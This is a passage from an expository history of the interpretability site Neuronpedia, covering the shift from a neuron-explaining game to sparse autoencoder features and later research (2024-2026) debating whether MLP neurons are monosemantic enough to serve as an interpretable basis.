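In the announcement, Lin and Bloom called themselves "cautiously optimistic" about sparse autoencoders and described the science as far from settled. If the technique was bad, they hoped the site would help researchers find that out sooner, by comparing it with other methods and by looking for features that did not do what they seemed to do. They also said Neuronpedia was not an AI safety organisation and was testing the narrower idea that it could speed up valuable research.

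A commenter then suggested that the technique could fail if autoencoders picked up patterns in the text, such as two things that often occur together, and these were mistaken for parts of the network.

The sparsity penalty makes this a real risk. Suppose a model represents French and legal language separately, as two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. On a French contract, both are active at strength 1. An autoencoder with a unit for each concept has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An autoencoder with a single unit for "French legal text" can reconstruct the same activity using one direction of length 1 halfway between the two. That unit's activation has to be √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. If the training text contains many French contracts, training may produce the combined unit, although nothing in the model corresponds to it.

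Bloom replied that the worry about combined features was reasonable, given the penalty, but that it was unclear how much it mattered in practice. The best evidence against the broader worry was an Anthropic experiment on a model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Autoencoders trained on it found many features for single tokens and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad categories such as computer code. These features looked noticeably different in some respects from those of a trained model, so an autoencoder's results depend on what the network has learned. Bloom wanted more experiments like this.

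But the random model can't settle the commenter's question, because a trained model also learns the patterns in its text. If French and legal language often occur together, representing the combination may be useful to the model. Bloom did not know what observation would distinguish a pattern the model uses from one that is only in the data, and ended the reply "a bit confused" about what the two of them meant by structure.

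The two did follow through on comparing methods. Neuronpedia later added a section for evaluating autoencoders. It also added data from AxBench, a benchmark of methods for controlling models, which let visitors browse "concepts" as an alternative to autoencoder features.

### Why the game ended

Lin explained the change a year later, in the March 2025 post on the site's history. Lin wrote that the game was interesting but "catering to one facet of a specific research question", and that Lin and Bloom wanted to serve more researchers with more varied interests. Lin credited Bloom with the direction. Lin was writing in retrospect and had an interest in the decision looking sensible, but the account agrees with the funding request from early 2024.

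Neuronpedia changed from a game to an explorer and from neurons to autoencoder features at the same time, but neither change depended on the other. Players had been explaining some autoencoder features since October 2023, so Lin could have kept the game and filled it with Bloom's features. Lin could also have built dashboards, search and lists for neurons, and the January search tool did cover neurons. The stated reason explains why Lin gave up the game, but not why Lin chose features over neurons. The evidence for that choice is Lin's January test, the new supply of autoencoders and the enthusiasm of researchers like Nanda.

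The explorer kept many parts of the game, including the top activations, the box for testing new text, the comments and OpenAI's method for writing explanations. The idea of a platform also partly predated the change, since in October 2023 Lin had hoped for a place where anyone could upload a model and get back features, explanations and downloadable data. The explorer dropped the points, the leaderboard, the pixel-art characters and the aim of teaching the public about AI safety. Lin had designed the game for people with no technical knowledge, but the announcement recommended that newcomers take a course.

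The number of features would have made it hard to keep relying on players. Bloom estimated that an earlier autoencoder had taken 20 hours to train and cost about $10. The twelve new ones took three hours each, so training them all would have cost about $18 at the same hourly rate. Scoring one explanation for each of their 294,912 features would have cost about $70,800 at the game's price of $0.24. If players had written each of their roughly 10,000 explanations for a different feature in Bloom's set, they would have covered about 3.4% of it.

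A language model could write a description for every feature, which makes a set searchable even when many of the descriptions are poor. That is a good reason to use one, but it does not make its explanations better than people's. Players had often outscored GPT-4, and Neuronpedia was now using a weaker model. A smaller group of volunteers could still have checked the features that researchers cared about most. The public lists and comments allowed some of this, but only by people who already had a reason to visit.

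### Growth after the change

Researchers supplied the features that Lin and Bloom had counted on. For GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* lists three further sets from May to July 2024, by Apollo Research (a safety organisation), OpenAI and Bloom. Lin also continued to upload other people's work and tell them afterwards. Heavy use once crashed the server while Lin was asleep, when anonymous visitors ran too many searches at once.

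On 31 March 2025 Lin made the site's code and data public, after pausing most new development for two months to prepare the release. By then Neuronpedia covered 11 models and held more than 50 million explanations and more than 60 million features and concepts, about a hundred times the number of dashboards announced a year earlier. Lin's small team had previously had to do the engineering for each collaboration. With the code public, researchers could add their own tools or run a private copy. Lin again described the site's purpose in terms of safety, as improving the chance that people could align powerful AI systems.

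Neuronpedia later expanded beyond sparse autoencoders, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, and its documentation, *Introduction*. A circuit tracer, added in June 2025 in the site's first collaboration with Anthropic, graphs the steps inside a model as it writes. Natural language autoencoders, added in May 2026, translate a model's activations into plain English, and the Jacobian lens, added that July, shows which concepts are present in a model's internal activity at each token. A separate viewer covers more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. In November 2026, Neuronpedia added 8.6 million MLP neurons.

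## Whether neurons were the wrong unit

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

In 2024 Lin and Bloom acknowledged that sparse autoencoders might be a bad technique. Within a year, researchers had found tasks where simpler methods beat them. AxBench, a benchmark from a Stanford group whose data Neuronpedia hosts, tested steering, which means pushing a model's answers towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than strengthening the matching feature.

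In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results from using autoencoders to detect harmful requests. Simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations did better than classifiers that used autoencoder features, and the team decided to put less effort into autoencoders. The team included Nanda and Conmy, Bloom's two mentors.

Dana Arad and colleagues defended the technique later that year in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They found that features chosen for the text that activates them often have little effect on the model's output. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, close to methods trained on labelled examples. The problem was therefore partly how people chose features, and choosing neurons by the text that activates them could also make neurons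 look worse than they are.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence for neurons than poor results for features do. It compared the two in circuits, the sets of units that together produce a particular piece of a model's behaviour, and found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. That weakens the usual reason for training a sparse autoencoder, since neurons are already part of the model and lose none of its information.

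### The old evidence for superposition

In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread the evidence that turned it away from neurons. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project whose scoring method the game borrowed, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

Some of that evidence came from Cammarata's own work with Chris Olah in 2019 on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought this was superposition, meaning that the network stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons and later neurons read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

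InceptionV1's last layer had also looked hopeless, with almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were similarly easy to interpret. The smallest versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together, which would have made the smallest versions the hardest to interpret.

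This is good evidence that the mess in InceptionV1 had another cause, but weaker evidence about language models. Elhage and colleagues had found that superposition is useful when concepts are rare, and text contains many names, phrases and facts that rarely appear. An image classifier may benefit less from superposition.

For language, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits found that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The OpenAI project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

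Whether a neuron has several functions depends largely on what counts as one function. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons coming to detect related patterns during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in a row. A player shown the trained neuron could reasonably have found it incoherent. A neuron for the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". A tool that looked only at earlier text had missed this.

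A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so this kind of explanation is convincing only if someone has observed the steps. Cammarata reports observing them and seeing the pattern everywhere. But the essay describes itself as a working hypothesis and the 90% as a rough figure that depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations.

### Neurons with two signs

Poles matter because many newer models, including Qwen and Llama, use a neuron design called SwiGLU. A GPT-2 neuron passes one weighted sum through a curve that never goes far below zero, so its strong activations are always positive. A SwiGLU neuron takes two weighted sums of the numbers it reads, $x$, and multiplies them after passing one through a curve:

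$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the gate sum is 3, SiLU turns it into about 2.86. The activation is then 5.7 if the other sum is 2, and −5.7 if it is −2. If the gate sum is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, and the corresponding activations are −0.28 and 0.28. The gate therefore mostly controls whether the neuron responds strongly, and the other sum controls the sign. A negative activation adds the neuron's output pattern in reverse, which can promote quite different words.

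Although 90% of poles have one main job, that doesn't mean 90% of neurons do. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole would count as two poles with one main job each.

### Goodfire's tests

Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of the neurons in such a model are in groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token.

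They first set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, leaving the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Swapping in one of Bloom's autoencoders raised GPT-2 small's loss by under 1% to about 8%. The models and methods are too different to rank neurons against autoencoders, but neurons don't look obviously worse.

Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that these activations were the easiest to describe precisely. This partly supports the game's use of top activations. But 20 snippets are a tiny sample of the top 3% of a neuron's activations, and Gurnee and colleagues had found that they can be unrepresentative.

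To find out what a neuron does, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons it influenced. They then grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Adam had asked for something like this in the 2023 launch thread. Tracing also makes similarity between the activating texts secondary for Tigges and colleagues, so a neuron can have one function even if its snippets look unrelated. Anyone who wants a label they can check by reading snippets may still find that neuron confusing.

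Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers gave to a judge model for several tests:

- **Detection:** the judge told passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** the judge predicted strong activations token by token. Putting the predictions in place of a switched-off neuron's real activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
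- **Writing new text:** from the descriptions, the judge wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these figures because random text rarely contains what the neuron responds to, so the explanation "the word 'cat'" would score about as well as "cat with a color before it". The simulation test is harder, and it is a better measure than the game's correlation score because it weights each error by how much it hurts the model's predictions.

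### The neuron that adds "John"

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, focuses on neurons' outputs. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap identified the concepts this vector represents and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

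They read the vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Neuronpedia's dashboards use the logit lens, $W_U f$, to find promoted tokens. The J-lens multiplies the vector by a matrix $J$ for the layer, giving $W_U J f$, to account for the later layers that the logit lens leaves out. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that $J$ is an average over many positions in text, and that some positions add enough noise to corrupt it.

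Shone and Dunlap's main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It responds to two prompts that look unrelated, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, through negative activations that add its vector in reverse. An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

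Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This bears on Bricken and colleagues' argument that training favours polysemantic neurons. In that argument, a neuron for contexts A and B has to promote both contexts' next tokens every time, which is the kind of double contribution that Shone and Dunlap rarely found.

The 1% doesn't cover everything people mean by polysemantic. For example, a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative never adds both at once. "John" is also a favourable example because layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where the next word matters more than which John it is. A neuron in the middle of the model might be harder to sum up in one word.

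Liu and colleagues had found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the same model, by sorting the texts that activate each neuron. The "John" neuron would have at least two meanings by that method but has one when judged by its output, so both results can be right.

The study also addressed two other objections to neurons, that representations seem to change from layer to layer and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. It found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

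*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. At steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods. DeepMind's team had likewise found that autoencoder features were worse at detection than trained classifiers, so neither unit is the best choice for that task. Neurons do have the advantage of needing no labels and no second network.

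### Objections to the revival

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends the test to 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

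inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left the model's shared expert alone, a group of neurons that works on every token. Counting it raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or 12% if all the neurons compete in one ranking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons saw them. inneratom-ai has not run that check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends less on what the token is.

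These corrections are fair, but they mostly concern the amount of work involved. Nobody can read 286,000 explanations for one token, though AI agents might be able to if each explanation is reliable. Whether each neuron has one main function is a separate question, and inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. Safety researchers want to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so the post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This is probably the most important objection for safety work. It applies to features as well, as the failure of Bloom's autoencoders on texts longer than 128 tokens showed.

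Some researchers still consider neurons the wrong unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image network AlexNet. The components captured more of what the network did and were easier to interpret. But AlexNet dates from 2012, and Cammarata blames older architectures for messy neurons, so both sides can accept this result. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still call neurons polysemantic, but they assume this and do not test it. They warn that a model's weights can link features that never occur together, which would be a problem even if the features were perfect.

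Linsefors (2026) offers a possible compromise in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. GPT-2 small fits the second point, since its 36,864 neurons all write into the same 768 numbers in the stream.

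Neuronpedia has two large sets of GPT-2 features from early 2024. If Linsefors is right, Bloom's set would still be useful because it works on the residual stream, but OpenAI's set splits up MLP neurons, so it would address a problem that may hardly exist. Lin compared OpenAI's set with neurons in the January test.

### Back to GPT-2 small

On 9 November 2026, the day before Goodfire's paper, Neuronpedia announced the release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million "community explanations". The headline spelled the site's name "Neuron"pedia. The timing suggests the release was related to Cammarata's essay and the interest around it.

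Language models probably wrote most of the 1.3 million "community" explanations, since that is about 130 times the number the game's players submitted. If each one explains a different neuron, they cover about 15% of the collection. The site also kept directions. The same release included *ICA Lens* (2026), which finds them with independent component analysis, an old statistical method for separating mixed signals that is faster than training an autoencoder.

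Neuronpedia lists GPT-2 small among the models in the neuron release, so the game's neurons are back on the site and make up about 0.4% of the total. But the Goodfire and Anthropic results come from much newer models and may not apply to GPT-2 small. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in that model. Reading these neurons' outputs as Shone and Dunlap did could therefore give poor results.

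GPT-2 small may also be less sparse. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 14,000 neurons per token, or 37.9% of its total, so it has about 37,000 neurons, almost the same number as GPT-2 small. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, more than a third of its neurons matter on any token, but this is a rough guess because the neuron designs differ.

Some GPT-2 neurons do have clear functions. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes several in the first layer, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method finds them using the model's weights and a single calibration text. Players would have struggled to explain that neuron, because they saw individual tokens marked, while its activation depends on the surrounding text. But a few examples from the first layer are weak evidence of how common such neurons are, or of what neurons do in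 layer 6, where the game began.

The game could have shown players what each neuron promotes as well as what activates it. A player who saw only snippets about password cracking and the Gospels would probably have skipped the neuron, but a list of promoted words with "John" at the top would have revealed the answer. Such a list would have been less reliable in layer 6, because half the model comes after it.

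It is still unclear how much of the problem lay in GPT-2's neurons. The models, the tools and the idea of what counts as one job all changed between the 2023 result of 1.7% and the 2026 result of 90%. Running Goodfire's agents on GPT-2 XL, the model used for the 2023 result, would show how much of the difference came from the models.
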